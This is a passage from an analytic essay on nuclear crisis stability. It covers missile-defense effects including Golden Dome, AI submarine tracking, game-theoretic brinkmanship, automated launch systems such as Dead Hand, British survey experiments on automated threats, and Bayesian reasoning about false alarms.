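The group also recommended that leaders put submarines to sea and bombers on alert early in a crisis, and that both governments learn to regard this as stabilizing. In the table above, sending five submarines out of port raises the index from 0.34 to 0.62. But the other side also sees them leave, and the index does not measure the reciprocal fear this can cause. Kent acknowledged this limit and did not think the other parts of crisis stability could be quantified. The calculation is therefore better support for keeping more submarines at sea all the time, which Kent preferred anyway, than for sending them out during a confrontation.

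Later work at Los Alamos also found that force design matters, at least for large forces. Canavan modeled two sides with 1,000 vulnerable missiles each and no submarines. When the attacker divided its warheads optimally, a side's ratio of C1 to C2 reached 1 only if every missile carried a single warhead. But when each side had 100 missiles, the ratio for three-warhead missiles was within about 10 percent of the ratio for single-warhead ones.

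### Why a partial missile defense scores worst

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to protect the whole United States from Soviet missiles. Supporters argued that it would strengthen stability. Kent disagreed, and the invented case shows why. Suppose a defense can stop a fixed number of warheads aimed at a country's valued targets but does nothing to protect its silos.

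| Warheads a defense can stop | Index if one side has it | Index if both sides have it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 1,500 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

A defense that can stop 1,000 warheads would stop all of the retaliation but only two thirds of a first strike. A country with such a defense escapes damage if it starts the war but suffers heavily if it waits, which Kent called conditional survival. If each side's defense can stop 1,500 warheads, neither side can hurt the other, and it makes no difference who goes first.

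Kent worked through a less symmetric example in which equal defenses would give the Soviets, but not the Americans, a reason to strike first. Each side could stop 3,800 warheads. The Americans had 5,000 missile warheads, including 1,500 that could threaten silos. The Soviets had 7,000, including 5,000 that could threaten silos. An American first strike on Soviet silos would fail completely, and 3,200 Soviet warheads would get through in reply. A Soviet first strike would get 1,200 warheads through to American silos, leaving the Americans with 3,800 warheads, all of which the Soviet defense could stop.

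Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, found what they called a sinkhole for the actual forces of about 1989, partway between peacetime and full alert. Stability was fairly robust with no defenses and with very strong ones, and it was worst when the American defense could stop roughly 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet one 2,000 to 5,000. Missile defenses do not stop bombers, so a large bomber force could have kept retaliation credible, but the Soviet bomber force was small and few of its planes were on alert. Kent and Thaler said there might be a level of defense high enough to handle accidental launches or a third country's missiles and low enough to do no harm, but the first phase of the American plan seemed to exceed it. When Kent briefed a senior official of the program, the official said, "This is where we want to be," and pointed to the middle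 of the chart, where stability was lowest.

### Golden Dome

President Trump's Golden Dome plan, which began with an executive order in January 2025, is supposed to protect the United States against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. In September 2026, the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, described a narrower first priority, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due by 2028, would use existing systems to defend against "rogue" states and surprise attacks on American leaders. The second, due by 2035, would use newer technology. Guetlein has put the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates about $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system broadly like the one in the order.

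Even the expensive version would let many warheads through in a large attack. The budget office assumed 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only ten targets at a time, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. If each target were a missile with ten warheads, this layer could stop 100 warheads, and the index in the invented case would fall from 0.62 to 0.60. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) explain in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* why so many interceptors are needed. An interceptor has to reach a missile during the few minutes the missile's engines burn, and most of the interceptors in orbit are too far away at that moment. They calculate that covering China's silo fields with only one interceptor for each missile would take several thousand interceptors under the most optimistic assumptions and tens of thousands under less generous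 ones. Russia and China could also attack the interceptors, add warheads or build faster-burning missiles.

A weak defense matters more if the other side's forces have already suffered a first strike. Suppose one country can stop 300 warheads. If its rival's submarines are safe, this defense lowers the index from 0.62 to 0.55. If the country can also sink the submarines, the defense lowers the index from 0.26 to 0.06, because it can stop the entire retaliation. Russian and Chinese planners therefore have reason to consider Golden Dome together with American tracking and accurate missiles, even if they agree with critics that Golden Dome could never stop a full attack.

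Adversaries also have to plan for what the system may become. In *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, Lamb and Grego (2026) expect them to respond to the program's ambitions and budget as well as its current capabilities, by adding warheads and new weapons that evade or destroy the defense. If the extra warheads could survive an attack, they would raise the index again, but the result would be an arms race. A response that restores crisis stability can therefore make arms-race stability worse.

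The same model partly supports the Atlantic Council's argument that Golden Dome would help guarantee an American second strike. In the invented case, a defense that stops the 400 warheads aimed at one country's silos raises the index from 0.62 to 0.88, because a first strike against that country no longer reduces its retaliation. A defense that stops 400 warheads aimed at other targets lowers the index to 0.52. Guetlein's priority of protecting leaders against a surprise attack is closer to the first kind of defense, since someone has to survive to order retaliation. But the space-based interceptors would have to hit missiles soon after launch, when it is hard to tell where each warhead is going, so Moscow and Beijing could not count on them to protect only silos and command posts.

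### Whether AI can find the hidden forces

In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a March 2026 interview, the two researchers accept that AI could help combine sensor data to track submarines and recognize the movements of mobile missiles in satellite images. They doubt this would be enough to end deterrence, because the ocean is vast and noisy and an attacker would have to find every submarine at once. Countries can also protect mobile launchers with decoys, camouflage, tunnels and night movement, or by attacking the satellites that watch for them.

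An attacker that must locate all ten submarines, with a 90 percent chance of locating each, has only a 35 percent chance of success if the chances are independent. On average, one submarine survives, carrying 70 warheads in the invented case. But the chances may well not be independent. Unexpected ocean conditions or a software error could defeat the tracking method and let several submarines survive together. An exchange model that uses only the average would not capture this possibility.

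On the other side, *AI and ISR*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites research suggesting that a moderately sized constellation of radar satellites could watch most likely deployment areas for mobile missiles almost continuously. The post builds on an argument by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that new technology is eroding both ways of protecting nuclear weapons, hardening and concealment. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* warns that a large lead in AI could put a rival's deterrent at risk, though its list of requirements shows how hard this would be. The attacker would have to prevent launch on warning and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers, all at once. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position in between, arguing that a country with a large technological lead could probably carry out such a strike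 but could not be certain enough of success to justify the risk.

The skeptics seem right that a perfect disarming strike is impossible with anything like present technology, but stability can get worse well before such a strike is possible. If tracking removes five of the ten submarines, the index falls from 0.62 to 0.34. Beliefs also matter, as they do with mobile launchers. Shanahan writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's trust in its ability to retaliate. One likely response is to build more weapons. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) expected arms races because a larger nuclear force is one way to offset better tracking.

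### How much depends on the weight and the targets

L has very little effect on the index. If L is 0, so that a government cares only about damage to itself, the index in the invented case is 0.66 with 1,000 warheads in retaliation and 0.11 with 300. If L is 1, so that damage not inflicted counts as much as damage suffered, the values are 0.56 and 0.10. Canavan conceded that adding the two kinds of damage is hard to justify, since they fall on different countries, and defended it mainly by arguing that the results are plausible and don't depend much on L.

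The index leaves out whether striking first looks better than peace, which depends heavily on L. In Canavan's version, peace also has a cost, L/(1 + L), because the rival remains undamaged. With L = 0.3, peace costs 0.23, only slightly less than the 0.25 cost of a first strike when both sides can sink all the submarines. If L is above about 0.33, the first strike costs less than peace, and a government with those values would attack a rival it knew to be harmless. In Kent's version, any nuclear war costs more than peace. That seems more sensible, since a government might want to cripple its enemy once a war has started without counting the enemy's survival as a loss in peacetime.

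Canavan found that uncertainty about who will strike first can still hold back governments with these aggressive preferences. In one case, with L = 0.6 and five warheads on each vulnerable missile, striking first scored 0.33, peace 0.38 and going second 0.74, where lower is better. A side would want a confrontation only if it was more than 88 percent sure of striking first.

The choice of targets changes the index itself much more than L does. Kent's list of what a country values included its population, war industry, leadership and some conventional forces. Canavan counted military targets such as airfields and ports, and whatever a country would need to recover from an attack. A leader who cared mainly about the largest cities would have a much shorter list.

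| Number of valued targets | Index with 1,000 warheads in retaliation | Index with 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| 3,000 | 0.59 | 0.17 |

With 200 targets, even 300 warheads destroy 78 percent of what a country values, so a first strike is still ruinous. Modelers also choose the shape of the damage curve. *Solvable Nuclear War Models* (Dalkey, 1964) describes an early RAND model which assumed that concern increases as damage approaches a critical level, but in Canavan's curve the first warheads do the most harm.

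Even the way of combining C1 and C2 can reverse a conclusion. Canavan reports that the ratio of C1 and C2 and the difference between them usually give similar results, but that C2 alone, which some Russian analysts used, can disagree strongly with both. If both sides in the invented case build defenses that stop 1,000 warheads, C2 falls from 0.68 to 0.53. An analyst who looked only at C2, which measures how badly each country would suffer from waiting, would call that an improvement, although the index falls from 0.62 to 0.07.

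The number of valued targets also affects how worrying partial tracking is. Losing five of the ten submarines cuts the index almost in half when there are 1,000 targets, but only from 0.98 to 0.90 when there are 200. To choose between these results, an analyst would need to know how much destruction a particular leader would accept, which better estimates of what AI can find at sea would not show.

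## Brinkmanship and automated launch threats

If two countries can both retaliate after any attack, neither has much reason to strike first, but their nuclear threats also become hard to believe. Suppose a government demands a disputed province and threatens nuclear war if its rival refuses. If the rival refuses, the government can carry out the threat and suffer devastating retaliation, or back down and lose only the province. The rival can see that backing down would be better for the government, so it has little reason to give way. Powell sees much of nuclear deterrence theory as an effort to solve this credibility problem. One solution is to threaten a risk of war, because a government might accept some risk of losing control of events even if it would never choose war itself. Another is to give the decision to a machine that will carry out the threat whatever its owner later prefers.

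### Threatening a risk

Threats usually have to be definite. A government that says it "may" retaliate admits it still has a choice, and its opponent will probably guess that it would rather do nothing when the time comes. Schelling found an exception, the "threat that leaves something to chance," in which "may" is believable because the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control.

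Accidents, false alarms and panic can start a war that no government chose, and they are more likely when forces are on alert. If Soviet leaders believed their own complaints about American alerts, they also had to believe that provoking a crisis was dangerous, even if Washington would never decide to attack. A limited war creates the same kind of danger. An armored column sent to reopen the road to Berlin might lose any serious battle, but its presence would raise the chance of a larger war that neither side wanted, and Moscow could lower that chance by giving way.

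Schelling pictured the brink in brinkmanship as a curved slope that gets steeper toward the bottom, where a person roped to an adversary may slip despite trying not to. The danger has to be real, so a government must do something that leaves everyone less sure the crisis is under control. It can't just announce that it was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. Similarly, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over" is hard to believe from someone who would also drown, but rocking the boat gets attention because it might tip over by accident.

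Threatening a small risk of war also leaves room for mistakes. If a government threatens certain war and has misjudged its opponent, it has to fight or back down. If it creates a one-in-twenty chance of war and the opponent goes ahead anyway, both still have a nineteen-in-twenty chance of surviving. Their survival would not prove that the threat was empty, because the risk was real.

### The most risk a side will accept

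The risk a government should accept depends on what it could win or lose. In a hypothetical game of Chicken, two governments dispute a province, and each can hold firm or concede.

| | Column concedes | Column holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Row concedes** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **Row holds** | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

Suppose Row knows that Column will eventually give way, but that there is a probability r of war before it does. If Row concedes now, it gets −10. If it holds on, it gets 10 with probability 1 − r and −100 with probability r. Holding on is at least as good as conceding when

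10(1 − r) − 100r ≥ −10

This simplifies to 110r ≤ 20, so the most risk Row should accept is 20/110, or about 18 percent. Powell calls this maximum a state's resolve and gives the general formula

R = (w + s) / (w + d)

where w is the value of prevailing, s is the cost of submitting and d is the cost of disaster. If Row were defending its own territory, so that conceding cost it 30 instead of 10, its resolve would rise to 40/110, or 36 percent. A one-in-twenty chance of war would therefore not be enough to move either of these governments, if each expected to win as long as war didn't come.

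Missile defense also raises resolve. If a defense reduced Row's loss from disaster from 100 to 60, Row's resolve would be 20/70, or 29 percent. Powell concluded that an American defense would make small nuclear states somewhat more likely to back down, but would probably raise the chance of nuclear weapons hitting the United States unless it was extremely effective. That chance would rise even if Washington judged the defense's quality correctly, because a protected government presses harder in a crisis.

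The 18 percent limit assumes that Column will hold out for a while and then quit. If both governments must instead choose at the same time, neither knows whether the other will hold. Let h be the probability that Column holds. Row's average payoff is 10 − 110h from holding and −10h from conceding, and the two are equal when h is 0.1. The same calculation applies to Column, so in the mixed equilibrium, where each side randomizes, each holds with probability 0.1. The chance of war is 1 percent, and each side's average payoff is −1. The break-even point is lower than 18 percent because conceding has a payoff of 0 if the other side concedes too.

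### Bidding up the risk

Powell models a crisis as something like an auction in which the highest bidder takes the prize and everybody pays the second-highest bid. The risk of war grows the longer the crisis lasts, and each government decides how long it is willing to hold out. The one willing to hold out longer wins, but both run the risk built up by the time the other quits.

No state would enter such an auction knowing it would lose. If both governments know which of them is more resolute, the less resolute one gives way at the start and there is no crisis. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute, and they are most dangerous when the balance of resolve is least clear. Even then, states in the model are cautious. In one of Powell's examples, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent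 runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent, because bidding more would improve its chances of winning but not guarantee victory. Critics have cited leaders' reluctance to run nuclear risks as evidence against brinkmanship theory, but the model predicts this reluctance.

According to Powell, the economist Barry Nalebuff found in 1986 that the total risk in such a game does not depend on how fast the danger grows, because both sides quit sooner when it grows faster. In this model, a launch system that only made each day of a crisis more dangerous would give its owner no advantage, because the owner would be just as eager to quit as its rival. To gain an advantage, the owner would have to give up its own ability to quit. Nalebuff's result assumes that both governments know how fast the danger is growing, which seems optimistic for a new and secret system.

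Schelling imagined a device that would do this. A black box spins a roulette wheel once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. Its owner shows the Russians that it will keep running until they comply and that nobody can stop it. The daily risk has to be small because the box might start a war before the Russians have time to comply. With the payoffs above, an owner that would otherwise have to concede should accept a total risk of up to 18 percent. The Russians would have 19 days to comply before the total passed this limit if the daily risk were 1 percent, or three days if it were 5 percent. They would have no reason to delay to test the owner's nerve, since defying an unstoppable box only leads to war. Schelling noted that a more automatic device may therefore be less risky, because it shortens the war of nerves.

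### Taking away the option to concede

A more conventional automated launch system waits for the rival to cross a line and then fires. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, compare switching one on to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of Chicken. Governments can also commit themselves by making public threats, putting missiles on hair-trigger alert or letting junior officers launch them. Barring a mechanical failure, those methods still leave the decision to a person, who may balk. A computer doesn't factor in the damage from nuclear war unless someone has programmed it to.

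If Row switches on such a system in the game above, the top line of the matrix disappears. Column must then choose between −10 and −100, so it concedes and Row gets 10.

This works only if Column finds out in time. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) recalls the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but fails to tell the Americans, so the machine destroys the world instead of deterring an attack. Column must also still be able to concede. If it has switched on a system of its own, neither side can back down and both get −100.

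Now suppose each government has a perfectly reliable system and both must decide at the same moment whether to switch theirs on. If neither does, they play the original game, which is worth −1 to each.

| | Column leaves it off | Column switches it on |
|---|---|---|
| **Row leaves it off** | −1, −1 | −10, 10 |
| **Row switches it on** | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

This is another game of Chicken, so the machines only move the original problem to an earlier decision. In the mixed equilibrium, each side switches its system on with a probability of about 0.11. The chance of war is then about 2 percent, twice what it was without the machines, and each side's average payoff falls from −1 to about −2. If the two sides can act at different times, whoever commits first wins, so each has a reason to switch its system on early, perhaps before anyone has tried to settle the dispute.

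Real systems can also fire when they shouldn't. Let a be the chance that Row's system launches by mistake, which would cost each side 100. If Column always concedes, Row's average payoff is 10 − 110a. Row breaks even with the original game when

10 − 110a = −1

so a is 0.1, or 10 percent. If Row would otherwise have had to concede, it could accept up to 18 percent. If diplomats could have persuaded both sides to back off, it could accept only 9 percent.

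A 10 percent chance of an unwanted launch is a large risk to take over a province. It is ten times the chance of war in the original game, and Row breaks even only because the benefit of winning offsets the extra danger. Column gets no such benefit, and its average payoff falls from −1 to −19. A government that counts only its own payoffs may therefore want a machine that leaves the two countries much worse off in total. The 10 percent limit also applies to the whole time the system is on, so a system with a 1 percent chance of a mistaken launch each month would exceed it in the eleventh month.

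### Proving that the machine is on

A government that claims it cannot stop its own launch machine has a reason to lie. If Row secretly keeps an off switch and Column believes the machine is unstoppable, Row still gets 10. If Column defies the threat, Row can turn the machine off and lose only 10. Whatever Column believes, Row does at least as well with a hidden off switch as without one, and Column can work this out.

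A government would also struggle to prove that its system has no off switch. A test could show that the system can launch a missile, but not that nobody could stop it in a real crisis. Engineers could also change the software afterward. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could combine a test with public statements that would be embarrassing to retract and private messages to the target. They also expect the claim to be more believable when the stakes are high, the country is technically capable and its leader has a reputation for taking risks.

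Column doesn't need to be certain that the machine is on and unstoppable, though. Let b be the probability it assigns to this, and assume that Row would concede otherwise. Column's average payoff is 10 − 110b from holding and −10 from conceding, so it should concede if b is above 20/110, the same 18 percent as before. This supports a suggestion by Schwartz and Horowitz that a government might prefer to leave its rival uncertain.

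But a threat that depends on partial belief is dangerous if the machine is real. If intelligence officers tell Column's leaders that the chance that it is on is only 10 percent, holding firm has an average payoff of −1 and looks like the better choice. If it is on, holding firm leads to a nuclear war that Column would have avoided with better information. Every past bluff makes this mistake more likely, because it gives leaders a reason to dismiss the next claim.

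### Dead Hand

The best-known attempt to automate nuclear retaliation was the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and its communications link to the leadership was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a relatively junior official in a protected bunker.

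Other accounts differ about this last step. Field describes three officers in the bunker whose job was to launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and trigger the launch of the remaining missiles. Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, mention no officers and describe the loss of contact as leading to the launch of the command missiles. If the officers could refuse, Dead Hand delegated authority to people and did not fully solve the credibility problem. A Council on Foreign Relations article, citing David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), reports that the Soviet Union considered a fully automated version in the early 1980s. Some form of Perimeter may still be in use.

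Perimeter may have made a launch on a false warning less likely. A leader who fears that an attack will prevent any order to retaliate has a strong reason to launch on warning. With Perimeter, Soviet leaders could wait to see whether the warning was real, because retaliation would not depend on their survival. Lowther and McGiffin think this was one of the system's purposes, along with discouraging the United States from targeting the leadership, though they acknowledge disagreement about it. The system also required both an explosion and a loss of contact, so a radar error alone should not have triggered it.

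The United States also once had an automatic device on its early B-52 bombers, which crews called a dead man's switch. It would detonate the bombs if enemy defenses had incapacitated the crew and the plane dropped below a set altitude.

### The proposal for an American version

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who have both worked on nuclear forces for the American military, first proposed an American dead hand in 2019. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shrinking the time to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. They later described the system in more detail. After an election, the new president would review attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and remind the president of the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would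 identify the attack, match it to a scenario and authorize the response itself. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each step, and the system would call in a human if they disagreed.

Lowther and McGiffin write that this design would not give AI decision-making authority, since the president would have made the decisions in advance. But in automatic mode, software would decide whether an attack was happening and which scenario it matched, and no person would have to approve the launch. Under the plan, the president could also use automatic mode as a commitment in a crisis by switching it on and telling the adversary.

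The main reply is that a country with assured retaliation has no need to hurry. Michael Horowitz, who later ran the experiments with Schwartz, told Field that a country with a secure second-strike force can tolerate changes in the speed of an attack because it can always retaliate afterward. In the previous section's invented exchange, 1,000 of a country's warheads survive a first strike. Firing before the attack arrives would save another 900, but that gain seems too small to justify letting software start a war. Lowther and McGiffin respond that a country launches a second strike only after it has suffered a first. That is true, but launching faster would not stop the incoming missiles either. It could prevent an attack only by making it look less attractive beforehand.

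*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) also disputes the claim that new weapons have changed the balance. Over a long flight, Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it would give leaders more time to move and issue orders, though its target would be harder to predict. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, could threaten ports but not a command center in Nebraska. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington since the Cold War.

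O'Brien doubts that a machine would understand a nuclear crisis as well as its supporters hope, because an adversary would feed false data to American sensors before a war and attack the sensors and communications networks once it began. Lowther and McGiffin had pointed to a program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, but in Go both players can always see every piece.

In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) answered critics that an AI system was only one of four options in the original article. The others were a stronger second-strike force, a willingness to attack first on warning of enemy preparations, and placing nuclear weapons near adversaries' borders to push them into negotiations. He also argued that critics expect perfection from AI while accepting human leaders who make mistakes under stress.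 He worried most that both the peacetime command network and the hardened one meant to survive an attack could fail before the president had chosen a response.

This last worry is the strongest argument for the proposal, but there are other ways to deal with it. O'Brien suggests more mobile command posts, backup infrastructure, aerial refueling for the president's plane, and sealed letters that tell submarine captains what to do if their government is gone. A captain with such a letter can wait days to be sure of what has happened.

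Automatic mode would also do little to make the threat of retaliation more credible. Most people already believe that the United States would retaliate for a nuclear attack on its own territory, so credibility is least in doubt there. Suppose switching the system to automatic lowered the chance of a nuclear attack during a crisis from 2 percent to 1 percent. If an unwanted launch would be about as bad as an attack, the switch would be worthwhile only if the chance of such a launch were below 1 percent. The owner of the coercive machine in the Chicken game could tolerate ten times as much risk, because it stood to win something it could not otherwise get.

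### Estonia in 2030

Dead Hand and the American proposal are both meant to deter a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a government could use the same technology for aggression by seizing territory and automating a threat against anyone who tries to take it back. Assured retaliation does not remove this temptation and may even increase it, since an aggressor whose ordinary threats nobody believes has the most to gain from automating them.

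No government is known to have tried this, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested it with three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, it is 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, and Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia. Estonia belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to defend each other, and Britain leads the NATO force stationed there. Schwartz and Horowitz chose Russia partly because of Dead Hand and partly because, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, it has made no public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons.

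All respondents in the main comparison read that Putin had publicly threatened the launch of at least one nuclear weapon against military or civilian targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. The launch would come immediately at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops in Estonia. The rest of the text differed between versions.

| | Human decision | Automated decision |
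|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Putin makes the final decision | "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision" |
| What happens when NATO acts | Not specified further | AI launches if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft |
| What British and American intelligence agencies confirm | Putin has given the order | Putin has given the order and the system is on |

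The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the British public, each of whom read one version. On average, they put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line 12.3 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. They were also more willing to back down, with 20 percent strongly opposing crossing the line when a computer was in charge, compared with 10.9 percent when Putin was. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent supported using missiles or aircraft, probably because of the promise to defend Estonia and because some thought Russia was bluffing.

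Respondents also put the chance of an accidental Russian launch more than 13 points higher with the automated system. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to work against Russia too, by making people feel more threatened, more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. They found no significant difference on any of these, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed opinion close to its limit.

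The sentence about who makes the final decision is strongly worded, and a real system might well have an override. For the second study, in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from both versions and surveyed about 1,060 more people. Respondents again found the automated threat more credible and thought an accident was more likely. The difference in willingness to back down was in the same direction as before but no longer statistically significant.

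In October 2024, the polling company YouGov surveyed 117 members of Parliament using the softer wording. Because the sample was so small, each MP read both versions of the threat, in random order. The MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. But they found both versions equally credible, putting the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent in each case, and saw no significant difference in the risk of an accident.

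### Why the MPs might have backed down

The MPs' answers don't fit the argument that automation works by making a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two other explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with it, and this uncertainty may have made them prefer to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought voters would more easily forgive a retreat from an unprecedented threat.

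The first explanation requires an addition to the Chicken game, in which only the average probability of a launch matters. An MP who thinks the chance of a launch is equally likely to be 8 percent or 70 percent should make the same choice as one who is sure it is 39 percent. If uncertainty alone made MPs more cautious, they were not simply averaging payoffs, and a cabinet might not do so either. The second explanation fits the model more easily, because it implies that the machine reduces the loss from submitting. If that loss falls from 10 to 5, resolve falls from 18 percent to 15/110, or about 14 percent, even though the threat is no more credible than before.

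With the invented payoffs, a government that saw a 39 percent chance of nuclear war would concede no matter who controlled the missiles. The MPs who still supported force may have thought the risk was lower than their colleagues did. They may also have thought that abandoning an ally would be much worse than losing a province, or that one nuclear explosion would be much less bad than an all-out exchange. If winning is as good as losing is bad, a 39 percent risk is acceptable only if disaster is less than about four times as bad as losing.

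### From survey answers to decisions in a crisis

The first two studies randomly assigned respondents to versions, so the differences between the groups probably come from the wording. But besides changing who was in control, the automated version included an additional public announcement by Putin, and its trigger mentioned deploying aircraft, which could sound broader than using them. Some of the 12.3 points may come from those details.

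The public's answers are evidence about the political pressure on leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public favored it. They also cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments, in which elites and the public generally responded to changes in wording in the same way. The MPs' views on credibility suggest that this doesn't always hold, although the different design makes a direct comparison difficult.

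None of these studies shows what a prime minister would do. The respondents answered alone, at no risk to themselves, and could not call Moscow, consult Washington, look for a way to disable the system or ask for another day. Most MPs are not nuclear experts and would not take part in the government's decision. The experiments measured only the target's reaction, so they can't show whether a Russian leader would accept the loss of control that makes the threat work.

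The survey probably differs most from a real crisis in its sentence about intelligence agencies, from which respondents learned that the machine was on. An aggressor would find this the hardest thing to prove. Schwartz and Horowitz included the sentence to compare strong versions of both threats, and they leave the effect of doubt to later research. In a real crisis, one agency might tell the cabinet that the system was active, another that Putin had kept an override, and a third that the announcement was a bluff.

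## False alarms and short decision times

When a warning system reports incoming missiles, a government has minutes to decide whether they are real. Ellsberg's critical risk is the probability of attack above which striking looks better than waiting, but Ellsberg took the government's estimate of that probability as given. An alarm raises the estimate by an amount that depends on how reliable the sensors are and how likely an attack seemed beforehand.

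### How an alarm changes the estimate

Let p be the prior, the chance of an attack on a given day as it looked before any alarm. The detection rate d is the chance that the system sounds an alarm if an attack comes, and the false-alarm rate f is the chance that it sounds one on a day without an attack. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

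The numerator is the chance of an attack that sets off the alarm, and the denominator is the chance of any alarm. Suppose a system detects 99 percent of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

| Prior chance of attack | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (peacetime) | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 3.9% | 80% |
| 10% (severe crisis) | 92% |

With a critical risk of 0.8, a government should ignore the peacetime alarm but would prefer to strike on the crisis alarm, even though the sensors are the same. About one in twelve crisis alarms would still be false. If the rival's forces were easy to destroy, so that the government's critical risk was only 0.2, a prior probability of attack of 0.25 percent would be enough for it to prefer striking on an alarm.

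The peacetime row is too pessimistic, because a 0.1 percent chance of attack every day adds up to about 31 percent a year. If the daily chance is one in a million, an alarm from the same system has only about a one-in-10,000 chance of being real. But nobody can measure the prior in a crisis, and *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that such figures may be fuzzy because they rest on so little evidence. If a president's advisers can say only that the prior is between 1 and 10 percent, the chance that the alarm is real ranges from 50 to 92 percent in the table.

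The threshold of 0.8 is also too low, because it assumes that a government that launches gets the full benefit of striking first. If the alarm is real, the enemy's missiles are already in the air. Take the earlier payoffs of 0 for peace, −80 for starting a war and −100 for absorbing an attack, and suppose that launching during a real attack is worth −95, because it saves some missiles but not the country. A mistaken launch then loses 80 and a mistaken wait loses only 5, so the threshold is 80/85, or about 0.94. The crisis alarm falls just short of that threshold. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* argues from missile accuracy and silo hardness that American missiles would survive an attack and that firing them early adds no deterrence. If so, waiting loses almost nothing and the threshold is close to 1.

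### One kind of sensor or two

A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If satellites and radar each have the error rates above and both report an attack, the chance that the attack is real is about 91 percent, even with a prior of 0.1 percent. If the satellites report an attack and the radar, working normally, detects nothing, the two signals cancel and the estimate returns to 0.1 percent.

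Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, use "launch on warning" to mean launching after one kind of sensor indicates an attack, and "launch under attack" to mean launching only after both satellites and radar indicate one. They assume that the United States and Russia require both kinds of sensor in calm periods and only one in a crisis, though neither government has made its practice clear. Their best guess is that Russian leaders would have 16 minutes to decide how to respond to land-based American missiles if they relied on one kind of sensor, and 11 minutes if they waited for both. If a submarine fired from nearby, they would have essentially no time.

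The American warning system once treated the prior expectation of an attack almost like a sensor reading. The command-and-control specialist Bruce Blair, quoted by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) in their *Appendix and Supplement*, explains that the North American air defense command, NORAD, gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence. Any two of them could justify a high-confidence warning. In a period of high tension, strategic intelligence might already have pointed to an attack, so one false signal from satellites or radar could have been enough. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable its sensors, so in a crisis it would have treated an unexplained outage as a sign of attack.

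### November 1979 and September 1983

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Software that simulated an attack had somehow got into the live display, which automatically sent the same picture to other command centers. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, which says that officers noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no such attack. They judged the warning false in less than six minutes. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, but Brown reported that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

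Several command centers had the same picture because they all got it from one computer. Anyone who counted the screens as separate confirmations would have been misled. The officers avoided this mistake because they could also see data directly from the sensors.

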